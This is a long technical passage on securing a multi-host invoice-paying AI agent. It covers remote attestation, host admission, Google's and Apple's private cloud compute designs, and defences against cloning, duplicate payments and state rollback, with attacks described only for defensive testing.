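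Three other methods can certify ownership. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a special signing key, but it works only for SEV-SNP and apparently isn't available to other organisations. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are open to any owner but cover only SGX and TDX. Data Center Execution Assurance, a proposal, relies on TPMs and takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds per quote. Sakurai considers this delay a drawback, though it would hardly matter for an invoice. The choice should depend mainly on which processors the hosts have and whether the bank wants to trust a TPM as well.

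All of these assume that the approved machines are physically safe. If a technician at B's data centre extracts B's key, the forgeries pass because B's chip is on the list, and they keep passing until somebody notices and revokes it. Ownership certificates also can't distinguish C from T, since the company owns both.

### Whether workload identity is enough

Many engineers would object that agents need nothing new, because programs on different hosts have worked together securely for years. With SPIFFE credentials, A and C can already authenticate each other and encrypt their connection, wherever they are.

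NIST's NCCoE received about 650 emailed responses to its February 2026 concept paper, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports how NIST's Ryan Galluzzo described them. Respondents disagreed about whether to evolve existing standards or start afresh, and most of those who expressed a view also seem to favour evolution. They named SPIFFE, SPIRE and the IETF's work on workload identity across different systems (WIMSE) as tools that could help. NIST will begin with baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who has delegated authority to them. It plans to consider consumers' agents as well as those inside companies.

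The response shows what people in the field prefer, but it isn't evidence that the existing standards are sufficient. The preference is still sensible, because these standards already handle naming, authentication, encrypted connections and the regular replacement of credentials, all of which a new system would have to rebuild. Otsuka and colleagues evaluated ten standards and guidelines and rated only one entry, SPIFFE and WIMSE, as ready for production use.

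The standards can also protect against splicing better than they usually do if the company includes the agent instance in each SPIFFE name. C's name would then identify it as the live agent's memory store, and T's would identify it as part of the test copy. If A accepts only the exact name it expects, the intruder's change to the network setting no longer works. This requires careful registration but no new cryptography.

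A valid credential shows that a program qualified for a name when the credential was issued, but the host may have changed since. The standards don't require the verifier to check all four hosts over the same period, and they don't stop two copies from each claiming to be the agent after a network failure. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but that no standard covers a chain in which each agent passes authority to the next.

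The link between credentials and attestation is unfinished too. In *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2025) pointed out to the WIMSE group that one of its drafts used TLS and another used attestation, and asked how the two fit together. The IETF has since set up a working group to tie evidence to individual TLS connections without changing TLS itself. If the group succeeds, the connection between A and B will be secured, but the company will still need a record of which hosts make up the agent. Forough and colleagues list combined attestation for chains of agents as an open problem.

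The company can test what its current system proves by running the splicing attack on itself. It points A at T, leaves T's valid credential in place and submits an invoice. If A checks only that the credential came from the company's SPIRE server, the lookup will succeed, and the bank will receive an order produced partly by the live agent and partly by the test agent.

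## Admitting machines to one identity

Host A accepted records from the test store T because it checked only that T's credential came from the company. To reject T, A must be able to check which hosts belong to its own instance of the agent. The company therefore needs a procedure for adding hosts to an instance, and it has to decide which machines will check a new host.

### Adding host B

Suppose A is already running the control program and the company has just rented B to run the model. Before B can join, someone at the company lists the agent's roles and what a host must prove to fill each one. The company signs this list with a key it keeps offline, so an intruder on one of the agent's hosts can't add a role or approve a different program.

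| Role | Which host may fill it | What the host must prove | What it may exchange data with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | A, recognised by its TPM | Approved start-up software and control program | The other three roles and the bank |
| Model | Any server whose chips are on an approved list | A genuine confidential virtual machine and GPU, with the approved model | Control program |
| Memory store | C, recognised by its TPM | Approved start-up software and storage program | Control program |
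| Tool worker | D, recognised by its TPM | Approved start-up software and tools | Control program |

Like Google's machine policies, the list has a version number so that nobody can bring back an old one. It also has an expiry date. The list leaves out instances because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, one agent configuration may run as thousands of them at once, and nobody could keep a signed list of those up to date by hand. The issuer, the separate service that already assigns an identifier to each control program, also assigns one to each instance.

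The issuer admits B in six steps:

1. B starts its confidential virtual machine and creates a key pair inside it. The private key never leaves.
2. B opens an encrypted connection to the issuer, and each sends the other evidence. B's evidence covers its public key, a nonce from the issuer and a value that belongs to this connection alone.
3. The issuer compares B's evidence with the list's entry for the model role.
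4. If everything matches, the issuer signs a short-lived credential for B's public key. The credential gives the agent's name, B's role, the instance identifier and the version of the list.
5. The issuer adds B to a record of the instance's members.
6. A and B connect, exchange credentials, and exchange evidence again, this time tied to their own connection. A checks that B has the model role in A's instance. B checks that A is the control program of that instance. Only then does A send an invoice.

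T now fails at step 6. Its credential is valid, but it names the test instance.

B also has to check A. Otherwise, any program that could reach B over the network could use the company's model as if it were the agent. B checks the issuer in step 2 for the same reason, since a false issuer could enrol B in an intruder's agent and then send B work.

B has to renew its credential every few minutes, and each time the issuer repeats steps 2 to 4.

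### Tying evidence to the connection

Steps 2 and 6 depend on a value *x* that belongs to one connection. Both machines calculate it from the secret that they share once the TLS handshake is over. B puts this hash in its evidence:

H(label || *x* || nonce || hash of B's public key || role || instance identifier)

As in Microsoft's AgentMesh design, the length of each variable field goes into the hash too.

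Suppose an intruder relays messages between A and B, using one connection to A, with the value *x*₁, and another to B, with the value *x*₂. Both ends contribute fresh random data to each handshake, so the intruder can't make the two values equal. B signs a hash computed from data that includes *x*₂. A computes the hash with *x*₁ instead, finds that it doesn't match, and closes the connection. A stolen copy of B's TLS key doesn't help the intruder, because the real B signs only values from its own connections.

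The connection therefore has to end inside B's confidential virtual machine, and the code that calculates *x* has to run there too. In many data centres, a load balancer in front of the servers decrypts traffic and encrypts it again. A's connection would then end at the load balancer, and B's evidence would never match, which is the correct outcome. Engineers should fix this by setting the load balancer to forward the traffic without decrypting it, not by switching off the check.

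This protection is weaker on host A. Its TPM signs whatever nonce the software supplies, so another program on A could request a quote containing the value from its own connection. The company should allow only the program that handles these connections to use A's attestation key.

### The membership record

Each entry in the record gives the time, the instance, the role, the host's hardware identity, its public key, its measurements and the credential's expiry. The issuer also links the entries with hashes, much as a TPM's register accumulates measurements:

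*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ || entry *k*)

These hashes reveal a changed entry only if someone other than the issuer has kept a recent hash, since the issuer could otherwise rewrite the whole record. A can send the latest hash to the bank with every payment order, which adds 32 bytes to each order and lets the bank check the record against that hash later.

The record shows which hosts could have contributed to an order, but showing which ones did requires each host to sign its own part. D signs the text and amount it extracted, C signs the account number, and B signs the proposed payment. Each signature also covers the session identifier, and A keeps the signatures with the order. If the company had done this before the splicing attack, an investigator would have found an account number signed with a key that was not in the record.

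### Who checks whom

The procedure above relies on a coordinator, the issuer, to check every host. The company could instead have every host check every other host, or let each host vouch for the next.

A group of *n* hosts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions. Four hosts have 6 pairs and need 12 checks, while 100 hosts have 4,950 pairs and need 9,900 checks. The evidence is different for every connection, so if 100 hosts recheck one another every minute, each has to produce 99 pieces of evidence a minute. A TPM that takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per quote would spend 30 to 54 seconds of every minute signing. Few agents need this much checking. In the invoice agent, only A talks to the others, so checking three pairs is enough.

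A coordinator has to check each host, whether there are 4 or 100. But if it fails, no host can renew its credential, and with three-minute credentials the whole agent stops within three minutes. Longer-lived credentials would keep the agent running for longer, but they would also give an intruder more time to use a stolen one. A company that can afford three coordinators could require signatures from any two, which would let it tolerate one that is dishonest or down.

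In a chain, A checks B, B checks C and C checks D. This is transitive trust, in which one host accepts another because a host it already trusts has checked it. A chain of *n* hosts needs only *n* − 1 checks, which is 3 for four hosts and 99 for 100, and no single host has to reach all the others. But a dishonest host puts every host after it in doubt. If one host is dishonest and is equally likely to be at any position, an average of (*n* − 1)/2 hosts come after it, which is 1.5 for four hosts and 49.5 for 100.

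A dishonest member here includes a host that an intruder took over after it passed its checks.

| Arrangement | Checks for 4 hosts | Checks for 100 hosts | What one dishonest member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 pairs | 4,950 pairs | Give false answers in its own role |
| Coordinator | 4 hosts | 100 hosts | An ordinary host can give false answers in its own role; the coordinator can admit invented hosts in any role |
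| Chain | 3 links | 99 links | Give false answers in its own role and vouch for invented hosts in every later position |

None of these arrangements prevents a host from reporting false information within its own role. An intruder who controls D can report the wrong amount on an invoice, no matter how many machines have checked D.

The damage in a chain also depends on its length and order. If A vouches to the bank for B, C and D, the chain extends only one step beyond A. If each host must vouch for the next, D should come last because it opens files from strangers. The company can also limit what each host may vouch for. Otsuka and colleagues describe a rule that each step in delegating authority must narrow the set of permitted actions. Applied here, the rule might let C vouch for a tool worker but never for a control program.

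For the invoice agent, the best choice is a coordinator plus direct checks on A's three connections. A compares the evidence from B, C and D with the company's signed list, which the coordinator can't change. A dishonest coordinator could still issue a credential to a fake model server, but A would refuse the connection unless the server's evidence also matched the list. This protection requires three extra mutual checks.

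### Google's Private AI Compute

Google built a system of this kind for requests that are too demanding for a phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the system runs Gemini models on the company's own TPU processors while keeping users' data private even from Google. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarized the results in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*.

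A request passes through several machines:

1. The phone sends it through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
2. A frontend server receives it over an encrypted session that ends inside protected hardware.
3. The frontend passes it to a group of servers that choose a TPU host.
4. The TPU host runs the model.
5. The answer goes through a safety filter on another protected server before it returns to the phone.

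The phone communicates only with the frontend. Behind it, each server checks the credentials of the next before sending any data, and Google issues those credentials only after a server's attestation matches Google's internal reference values. Google describes the result as transitive trust between the servers.

According to the review, each server creates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation report. Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, checks the report and returns a signed, time-limited token for that key. Servers then accept each other's tokens. An expired token could still work on a server whose clock was wrong, so Google also protects its time signals against forgery.

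The frontend also depends on Keystore, a separate Google service that holds the private key matching the public key built into the phone's software. Keystore decrypts for the frontend only if the frontend has a token from Borg Prime. The phone therefore relies on Keystore, which relies on Borg Prime to check the hardware evidence.

Google calls this transitive trust, but the servers form a chain only in the path that data takes. Borg Prime coordinates admission, and Anderson and colleagues call it the central gatekeeper. A compromised frontend could read the requests that passed through it, but it couldn't create a token for another machine. If Borg Prime issued a false token, a modified frontend could copy users' data to an outside system, and only the hidden internet addresses would still protect users.

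Anderson and colleagues think that only Google as a whole organisation could do this, because separate internal procedures protect Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPUs from any one employee. They also regard Google's power as unavoidable, because Google designs the chips and the chips have to process the data unencrypted. Methods for running a modern model on encrypted data are still millions to billions of times too slow. This is a reasonable defence of a system in which one company makes the chips, runs the servers and writes the software, but a poor reason to copy the design for the invoice agent, whose hardware makers, hosting provider and owner are different companies. For that agent, A's direct checks can remove much of the coordinator's power with little extra work.

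### What NCC Group found

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, which ran from April to September 2025, and on the public summary. They reported eleven findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low risk and four as informational. Several of the findings concern attestation.

The code that sets up the phone's session with the frontend didn't limit how much attestation data one side could send before the handshake, so an attacker could send enough to exhaust the other side's memory. The session protocol also didn't keep a complete transcript, a running record of all the messages that both sides can compare. An attacker may be able to alter messages missing from the transcript without either side noticing. Anderson and colleagues rated the risk as low but could not determine how easily someone might exploit it. They also called the check on keys from Android phones fragile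 and possibly insecure.

Anderson and colleagues made an observation that didn't count as a finding but is relevant to writing an admission check. A function in the session code checked that each successful attestation result belonged to the current connection, but it also reported success when there were no successful results to check. This should not happen in normal use, but a fault elsewhere in the program could cause it, so they suggested that the function should fail unless it had confirmed at least one result.

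They also found two different sets of settings that would produce the same hash, because the recipe joined fields with single spaces but allowed spaces inside a field. They expected this to do little harm. Google said it was working on the findings, and it had already fixed some of the smaller faults.

The review left out the phone apps, the AMD-based platform that protects the frontend's memory, and the code of ALTS, the protocol that Google's servers use among themselves. The consultants did check that the servers used ALTS correctly. The results therefore support the design of the admission system more than the hardware isolation beneath it.

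Outsiders could check very little themselves in November 2025. Google published hashes of the server programs in a public ledger before using them, but an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to confirm that the servers were running those programs. The instructions for auditors didn't explain how to tell whether a signing key was the right one, so a signature from a malicious key would have passed. Anderson and colleagues also couldn't tell whether some security settings were in separate files that the internal log didn't cover. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

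### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar service, introduced in 2024, in which the user's device does a job that Borg Prime does in Google's system. Each server sends its attestation to the device, which compares the software measurements with a public log, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Apple has also released the source code that creates and checks these attestations, as its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains.

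At first the service used only Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which Google Cloud uses as a root of trust for checking how a machine starts. Apple still controls the software, and Apple devices accept only software that it has approved.

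Apple added two protections because it no longer makes or houses the hardware. It keeps a ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. Apple can add entries, but nobody can remove them without detection. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the evidence about its software must come from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies.

Titan is the clearest example of why a second root is needed, because Google both makes the chip and runs the data centre. If the evidence came from Titan alone, Google would be vouching for its own machines. A dishonest maker of a TEE could presumably forge the chip's evidence too, since Sakurai notes that the maker knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. With two independent roots, a forger has to compromise both, although one technician may be able to reach both chips in the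 same server.

The ledger is also needed with two roots. Without a record of which chips share a server, an intruder could combine reports from two machines and present them as coming from one. Including a hash of one report in the other would not prevent this, since software on the second machine could cooperate.

A ledger entry can show that a server belonged to the fleet when someone recorded it, but not that the server is still in the building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) argues more generally that attestation does not show where a machine is, so it treats location as something that needs separate proof.

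Apple made two other choices that would suit host B. It keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a fault in the program that reads requests is less likely to expose them. It also attests the host system that runs the confidential virtual machines, whereas many designs treat the host as hostile and don't measure it. A measured host is less likely to be running software that spies on the virtual machines through timing or other side channels.

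Not all of these protections were in force at the start, as Apple said in June that it would phase them in during a summer preview. Apple (2026) publishes a SOC 3 report, a public account of a company's controls, for the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute machines for use. The report covers May 2025 to April 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced the extension.

### Agents inside Private Cloud Compute

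Apple has also adapted the service to agents that use several machines. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a revision of Apple's security guide in July. The guide's outline now includes "Transitive Trust", "PCC Agent" and "Multi-Turn Agent", and ConductAtlas reproduces a one-line description of each.

Under transitive trust, one server checks the attestations of other servers for the user's device. PCC Agent runs an application's steps on a "proxy" server and coordinates the tools it uses on other servers. The Multi-Turn Agent does this for longer conversations over a connection that stays open, and limits how much it carries over from one request to the next.

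Host A is in much the same position as the proxy, since it checks B, C and D for the bank. Because the proxy checks the servers, an agent can call a new tool without the user's device having to check another machine each time. However, a compromised proxy could accept a false server, and the device would learn of it only if it could inspect that server's evidence itself. A builder who copies the pattern should have the proxy keep the evidence it accepts and pass it on when asked.

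When requests are independent, a device can choose and check a new server for each one. In a long conversation, the first check becomes outdated, so the invoice agent should regularly repeat the checks between A and its other hosts while their connections stay open.

Independent researchers have tested part of the service, and the results are a reason for caution about published code. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, studied the software on Apple's devices and ran their experiments between December 2025 and early March 2026, before the extension to Google Cloud. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes. But when they changed the tokens that prove a user may use the service, the servers were less strict than Apple's documents and code suggested:

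- Apple's documentation described a check that each one-time token came from the same device's longer-lived token. Requests still worked with tokens from another Mac.
- One-time tokens worked between two and five times.
- The published server code checked the signature on the longer-lived token. Requests still succeeded after the researchers had overwritten the signature with zeros.

These faults show that a check can exist in published code without being active in the service. They concern users' permission to send requests and are not evidence that a device would accept a false server. If a setting switched off the signature check, a hash of the program alone would not change. NCC Group raised the same problem about security settings outside Google's log, and the company should include such settings in the measurements on its signed list.

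Dittmar and colleagues add that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from source and get identical files. Apple publishes the files it runs, so researchers can examine them, but they can't easily confirm that a file came from the source code they have read.

### Hardware from different makers

The invoice agent already produces three kinds of evidence: TPM quotes, AMD reports and NVIDIA reports. Each has its own format, certificates and list of known flaws. *Towards Heterogeneous Remote Attestation Protocols* argues that a large system will probably have to handle such a mix, because its operators will rarely all agree on one technology. The paper also points out that some operators have no choice, since small devices with Arm processors seldom have a TPM.

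If all four hosts had to check all three evidence formats, the company would need to maintain twelve sets of checking software, compared with three for a single verifier. The verifier can check each kind of evidence and sign a result in a format that every host can read. This fits the coordinator arrangement, but the result must include the hash that ties the evidence to a connection, or A loses its protection against relays.

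In *TrustMee* (2026), the evidence arrives with the software needed to check it. A general-purpose verifier confirms the signature on that software and then runs it on the evidence. The verifier no longer needs an update for every new processor, which would help a company that rents GPUs from several providers. But whoever holds the signing key could release checking software that accepts any evidence. The company should use its signed list to name the exact versions it accepts, and run them where they can't reach the verifier's keys.

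A common format can also hide differences in the evidence. A TPM quote and a confidential virtual machine's report may both produce a "pass", but the quote doesn't show that the machine's administrator can't read the agent's data. *Towards Heterogeneous Remote Attestation Protocols* describes TPMs as generally weaker than Intel SGX. The result should therefore include the kind of hardware that produced the evidence, and the signed list should specify which kinds are good enough for each role. Otherwise the GPU provider could replace B's protected server with an ordinary one that has a TPM, and A might keep sending it invoices.

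Some companies want more than one kind of evidence from the same server. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2025) describes the case of a large business that wants the memory protection of Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP without relying entirely on the processor's maker for proof. A TPM from another company can provide a second root of trust, as in Apple's design. Both kinds of evidence should cover the same public key.

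### Trying to admit the wrong host

Before B handles a real invoice, the company should make several attempts to get the wrong machine accepted:

- Connect to A with a valid credential but no evidence. A should refuse, even though there is no bad evidence to reject.
- Point A at T again. A should now refuse the connection.
- Copy B's TLS key to a machine between A and B, and relay genuine evidence through it. A should refuse because the evidence belongs to a different connection.
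- Have the issuer sign a credential for a server that isn't on the approved list. If A accepts it, A is relying entirely on the coordinator.
- Switch off a security check through a settings file, leaving the program alone. The host's measurements should change.
- Shut down the issuer. The agent should keep working until its credentials expire and then stop. If payments continue after that, some part of the agent is ignoring the expiry time.

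## Handling copies, moves, restored state and removal

Suppose the issuer has admitted host A, which runs the payment core, the small program that checks each payment and signs it. The core keeps a list of the invoices it has paid so that it never pays one twice. Then someone who can start programs on A starts a second copy of the core. Each copy keeps its own list, so each can pay the same invoice once. The bank receives two payment orders for that invoice, both backed by valid evidence.

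### Evidence does not count copies

Two copies of one program should have the same measurement, and each can sign a fresh nonce. The verifier learns that an approved copy is running, but not how many are running.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attacker can exploit a cloned program on Intel SGX. When a protected program saves data to disk, the processor encrypts the data with a key that depends on the chip and the program's identity. A second copy on the same chip gets the same key, so it can read any secret the first copy saved, including a signing key that the company sent only after attesting the first copy. Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot distinguish the two copies.

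Briongos and colleagues analysed 72 SGX applications and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning attacks, including nine of the 14 databases. An attacker usually exploits a database by connecting each user to a different copy. If someone did this to the invoice agent's memory store, an employee could mark a supplier's account as stolen in one copy while the control program kept reading the other.

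*No Forking Way* (2023), from the same group, introduced a clone detector called CloneBuster. A protected program fills certain parts of the processor's cache with its own data and times how long the data takes to read back. A clone uses the same parts and pushes the data out, so slow reads reveal it. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms, and it adds only about 800 lines of code. But it detects only clones on the same machine, so it would miss a second payment core on host E.

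A complete defence needs a trusted third party that keeps count, and Briongos and colleagues object that such parties are hard to find in practice. The company already has one in its issuer, which can refuse to register a second key for the same role. This works only if the core never saves its private key to disk, where a clone could read it, so the core should create a new key and enrol again after a restart.

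### Work that may have copies

The company can run as many invoice readers and model servers as it likes, provided that only one host at a time may send payments. Ten copies of the reader extracting text from the same invoice waste some electricity, but if two copies pay it, the supplier gets twice the money. The rule should therefore apply to particular actions and not to the whole agent.

Clones can undermine anonymity as well as spending. Some services mix many users' requests together so that nobody can tell who sent which. Briongos and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat this by giving each user a separate copy of the mixing program, so that no user's requests are mixed with anyone else's.

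The core can also guard against duplicate payments by deriving an identifier for each payment from the supplier and the invoice number. If the bank agrees to execute only one order per identifier, two copies may both try to pay an invoice, but only one will succeed. This takes little effort, and the company should use it if the bank offers it. However, it does not help when two copies take conflicting actions, such as one blocking a supplier while the other pays that supplier's next invoice.

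### Three ways to hold the signing key

The company wants payments to continue when a server fails, so it installs the payment core on A, E and a third host, F. It could put the same signing key on all three. It could let each host generate its own key, then certify all three keys under the agent's name. Or it could split one key into three parts so that signing requires any two hosts. The two hosts don't reveal their parts to each other, and the bank checks the signature with a single public key.

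| Arrangement | A thief takes what one host holds | One host breaks down | One host loses contact with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same key on every host | The thief can sign as the agent, and the company must replace the key everywhere | The other two can sign | All three can still sign, and the bank can't tell which one did |
| One key per host, under a common certificate | The thief can sign until the bank rejects that key or its certificate expires | The other two can sign | All three can still sign, but the bank can tell them apart |
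| Split key, two of three must sign | The thief can't sign, and the company can replace all the parts without changing the public key | The other two can sign, but a second breakdown stops payments | The isolated host can't sign; the other two can |

Suppose each host has a 1 per cent chance of compromise, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder can sign a payment is:

- with the first two arrangements: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03
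- with a split key: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is a hundredfold improvement, but most of it disappears if one administrator has access to all three hosts. Splitting the key also makes it less available. By the same arithmetic, if each host is out of service 1 per cent of the time, a split key is unusable for about 2.6 hours a year. The other arrangements are unusable only when all three hosts are down together, which is about half a minute a year.

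Splitting the key achieves little unless each host checks the order for itself. If E signs whatever A sends, an intruder on A can get any order signed. If every host refuses to sign a second order for the same invoice, the split key also prevents double payment, because any two pairs of the three hosts share at least one host. Both orders could go through only if that shared host were dishonest.

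One key per host is the best choice for ordinary invoices, because the bank can see which copy signed and block only that one. For payments above some amount, the bank could require ordinary signatures from two hosts, which takes no special cryptography on either side.

### Why silence settles nothing

If each host has its own key, A, E and F can all pay at the same time, so the company has to put one of them in charge. Suppose it chooses A and keeps E in reserve, and A then stops responding.

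When the coordinator stops hearing from A, A may have crashed, its connection to the coordinator may have failed while its connection to the bank still works, or its program may have frozen and be about to resume. The coordinator can't tell these cases apart, so any rule it follows leads to the same decision in all of them. If the rule puts E in charge, two hosts can pay when only A's connection to the coordinator has failed, but if the rule is to wait for A, nobody pays when A has crashed. The longer A is silent, the more likely it is to have crashed, but the coordinator can never be certain because a network has no guaranteed maximum delay.

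Spina and colleagues consider a host failed after two silent intervals. That rule is good for deciding whether to trust A, but it doesn't stop A from sending payments.

### A 30-second lease and a number that only rises

The usual solution is a lease, a permission that expires unless the holder renews it. Services that pick a single holder among many machines are an old idea. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) described one that Google had already used for more than a year, with tens of thousands of clients on some installations.

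The company sets up three coordinators and requires two of them to approve each lease. Any two pairs share a coordinator, so at least one of the coordinators approving a lease has a record of the previous one. A lease lasts 30 seconds and carries a fencing number one higher than the previous lease's. The coordinators sign the number and the holder's public key together, so that a host can't forge a higher number.

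| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The coordinators grant A a lease with number 41. |
| 20 | A's program confirms that the lease has 10 seconds left and prepares to pay an invoice. It freezes before the order leaves. |
| 30 | The lease ends without a renewal. |
| 35 | The coordinators grant E a lease with number 42. E registers 42 with the bank and receives a list of the payments already made. |
| 40 | E pays the invoice. |
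| 50 | A's program resumes where it stopped and sends its order with number 41. The bank has already recorded 42, so it refuses. |

In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) describes this failure with a program that pauses to reclaim memory. The program checks its lease correctly, but the check is out of date by the time the program acts. Even a perfect lock service can't prevent this, because the mistake happens after the check.

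The bank therefore has to do the final check. If *m* is the highest number it has recorded, it accepts an order with number *n* only when *n* ≥ *m*, and then sets *m* to *n*. In the documentation for Hazelcast, a data platform, the receiving service also rejects the returning holder. If the bank won't keep such a number, the company can keep it in its own gateway and send every order through that. But then the company has to make sure there is only one gateway.

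E has to register its number before it does anything else. Otherwise, A's frozen order could arrive at second 37, when the bank had recorded no number higher than 41. The bank would pay the invoice, and E would pay it again three seconds later.

Leases also depend on the clocks of both the lock service and its client, according to the documentation for etcd, a store that many clusters use for coordination. The timings here assume that all the clocks run at nearly the same speed. If each is accurate to within 1 per cent, A's 30 seconds may last 30.3 real seconds, and a coordinator with a fast clock has to count to about 30.6 to be sure they are over. Waiting until second 35 leaves plenty of room. A must count from when it requested the lease, not from when the answer arrived.

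An attacker may also tamper with the clock that a protected program uses. *TriHaRd* (2025) proposes a protocol for trusted time that resists changes to a clock's speed or setting, partly by checking clocks for consistency. A payment agent can usually do without this protocol because the fencing numbers don't depend on time. If the clocks are wrong, A and E may both act as the holder, but the bank still refuses the lower number.

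Payments continue if one coordinator fails, but if two fail, nobody can renew, and payments stop within 30 seconds. Two dishonest coordinators could grant A and E the same number, so the bank should raise an alarm if two different keys ever sign orders under one number.

### Version 97 in place of version 108

Someone can also make an agent repeat itself by removing its recent memories. Suppose the memory store on C has reached version 108. An intruder who controls the disk replaces it with a copy of version 97 and restarts C. Every signature and hash is correct because the storage program itself encrypted and signed version 97. But the last 11 updates are gone, including one that replaced a supplier's account number after a thief took over the old account.

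Restoring the payment core's own records is even worse. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) describe a protected program that enforces an account balance of 300. The owner sends 100 and then 200, which leaves nothing, then restarts the program with its first saved state, and the balance is 300 again. In the invoice agent, the same attack would restore the day's spending limit. *MammothDP* (2026) describes this attack on systems that limit how much anyone can learn from private data. Restoring an old saved state lets an attacker use up the same privacy allowance twice.

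The defence is to keep the latest version number somewhere the intruder can't lower it. When C restarts, it compares that number with the one in its saved state. The saved state has 97 instead of 108, so C stops.

A hardware counter is the obvious way to detect restored state, because it can only go up. Matetic and colleagues measured Intel's SGX counter and found that each increase took between 80 and 250 milliseconds, and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. It would last three days if updated every 250 milliseconds, but almost three years at 1,000 invoices a day, so speed and wear hardly matter here. More seriously, removing the battery from the machine's circuit board or reinstalling Intel's software deleted every counter. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) adds that Intel TDX and AMD SEV have no trusted counters, so a company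 that uses either needs a TPM, another security device or a separate counter service.

ROTE keeps the counters on several machines. Before C accepts an update, it sends the new number to the other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it asks them for the number again. Matetic and colleagues give the size of the group as:

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

Here *f* is the number of machines that an attacker may control and *u* is the number that may be unreachable. C can wait for at most *n* − *u* answers. Any two sets of that size share at least *n* − 2*u* machines, which is *f* + 1, so at least one honest machine took part in both the last update and the current check. The company's three coordinators could keep the number if at most one is unreachable and none is compromised. To tolerate one unreachable coordinator and one compromised coordinator, the company needs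 four.

On a local network, ROTE added only 1 to 2 milliseconds to an update. An attacker's remaining option is to reset the whole group to its initial state, so the machines should not all be in one building under one administrator.

Angel, Basu and colleagues built a similar service, *Nimble*, for cloud providers. C sends a nonce with its question, and a majority of small protected programs sign the nonce together with the latest entry. If C saves version 109 but crashes before Nimble records it, C finds on restart that its saved state is exactly one version ahead of the counter and completes the update. Angel and colleagues put much of their effort into replacing the machines that keep the record. A provider has to replace them constantly, and a careless method would let it start a new group of machines with an old counter value.

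### Counters and clones

Three of the 14 vulnerable applications that Briongos and colleagues found already used counters. Their attack on BI-SGX, a system for research on private data, shows how counters can fail. They considered a version with a proposed fix that gives each saved record a number from a counter. An attacker runs two copies and pauses one so that both increase the counter before either reads it. If the counter started at 108, both copies read 110 and save different records under that number, and both records are valid.

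Nimble avoids this by requiring each write to specify its intended position. If two copies try to write entry 109, the service accepts one write and rejects the other. The copy whose write was rejected must then read the latest state before trying again. The copies therefore share a single history. A copy that answers from its own memory can still be out of date, so the payment core should check the number before every payment, not just after a restart.

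The company's other machines can also help. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a protocol in which a service's clients jointly detect forks and restored state. *HarborMaster*, by Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, applies a related principle to clusters of protected machines, which is that a rollback breaks cause and effect. If A has already acted on version 108, version 97 on C can't be current. The invoice agent can get some of this protection with little extra work by putting the memory version in each payment order, so that the bank notices if the number ever decreases.

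### Getting the state back

Recovering from a rollback takes more than detecting it. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes detection, where the application never runs on old data but may have to stop for good, from resistance, where it also recovers. C can detect the rollback with a counter, but it needs a copy of version 108 on another machine to recover. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) gives a method for recovering state from other copies without trusted counters or persistent storage. The method works even if any number of the copies roll back, as long as rollbacks don't happen too often.

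Sometimes the company itself will want to restore version 97, perhaps because a faulty update corrupted everything after it. A counter that refuses all old states would prevent this. Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, allows a restore if an authorised person requests it, and records who asked and why in a log that reveals tampering. The contents of version 97 would return as a new version, 109, so the counter would never go down. Rebound also protects the list of eligible versions. Otherwise an intruder could use an old list to trick an administrator into restoring a version that the company had since banned. When Burke and colleagues used Rebound to protect software releases, it added less than a second to the build time of simple projects and under 5 per cent to that of complex ones.

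Restoring the agent's memory to version 97 doesn't reverse the payments made since then. Before the agent resumes, the company has to get the bank's list of those payments and re-enter them in the restored memory.

### Moving a confidential virtual machine

Cloud providers move virtual machines between servers to repair hardware and update software. Suppose E is a rented virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The provider's ordinary software can't read E's memory, so it can't simply copy it across. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, describe how the move works:

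1. Each server runs a small protected virtual machine whose only job is migration. The one on the old server has been attached to E since E started.
2. The two migration machines check each other's evidence against a policy, which specifies the permitted settings and the lowest acceptable security versions.
3. They exchange the encryption keys for the move.
4. The old server sends E's encrypted memory while E keeps running, and sends again any pages that change.
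5. E stops briefly while the server transfers the rest of its working state.
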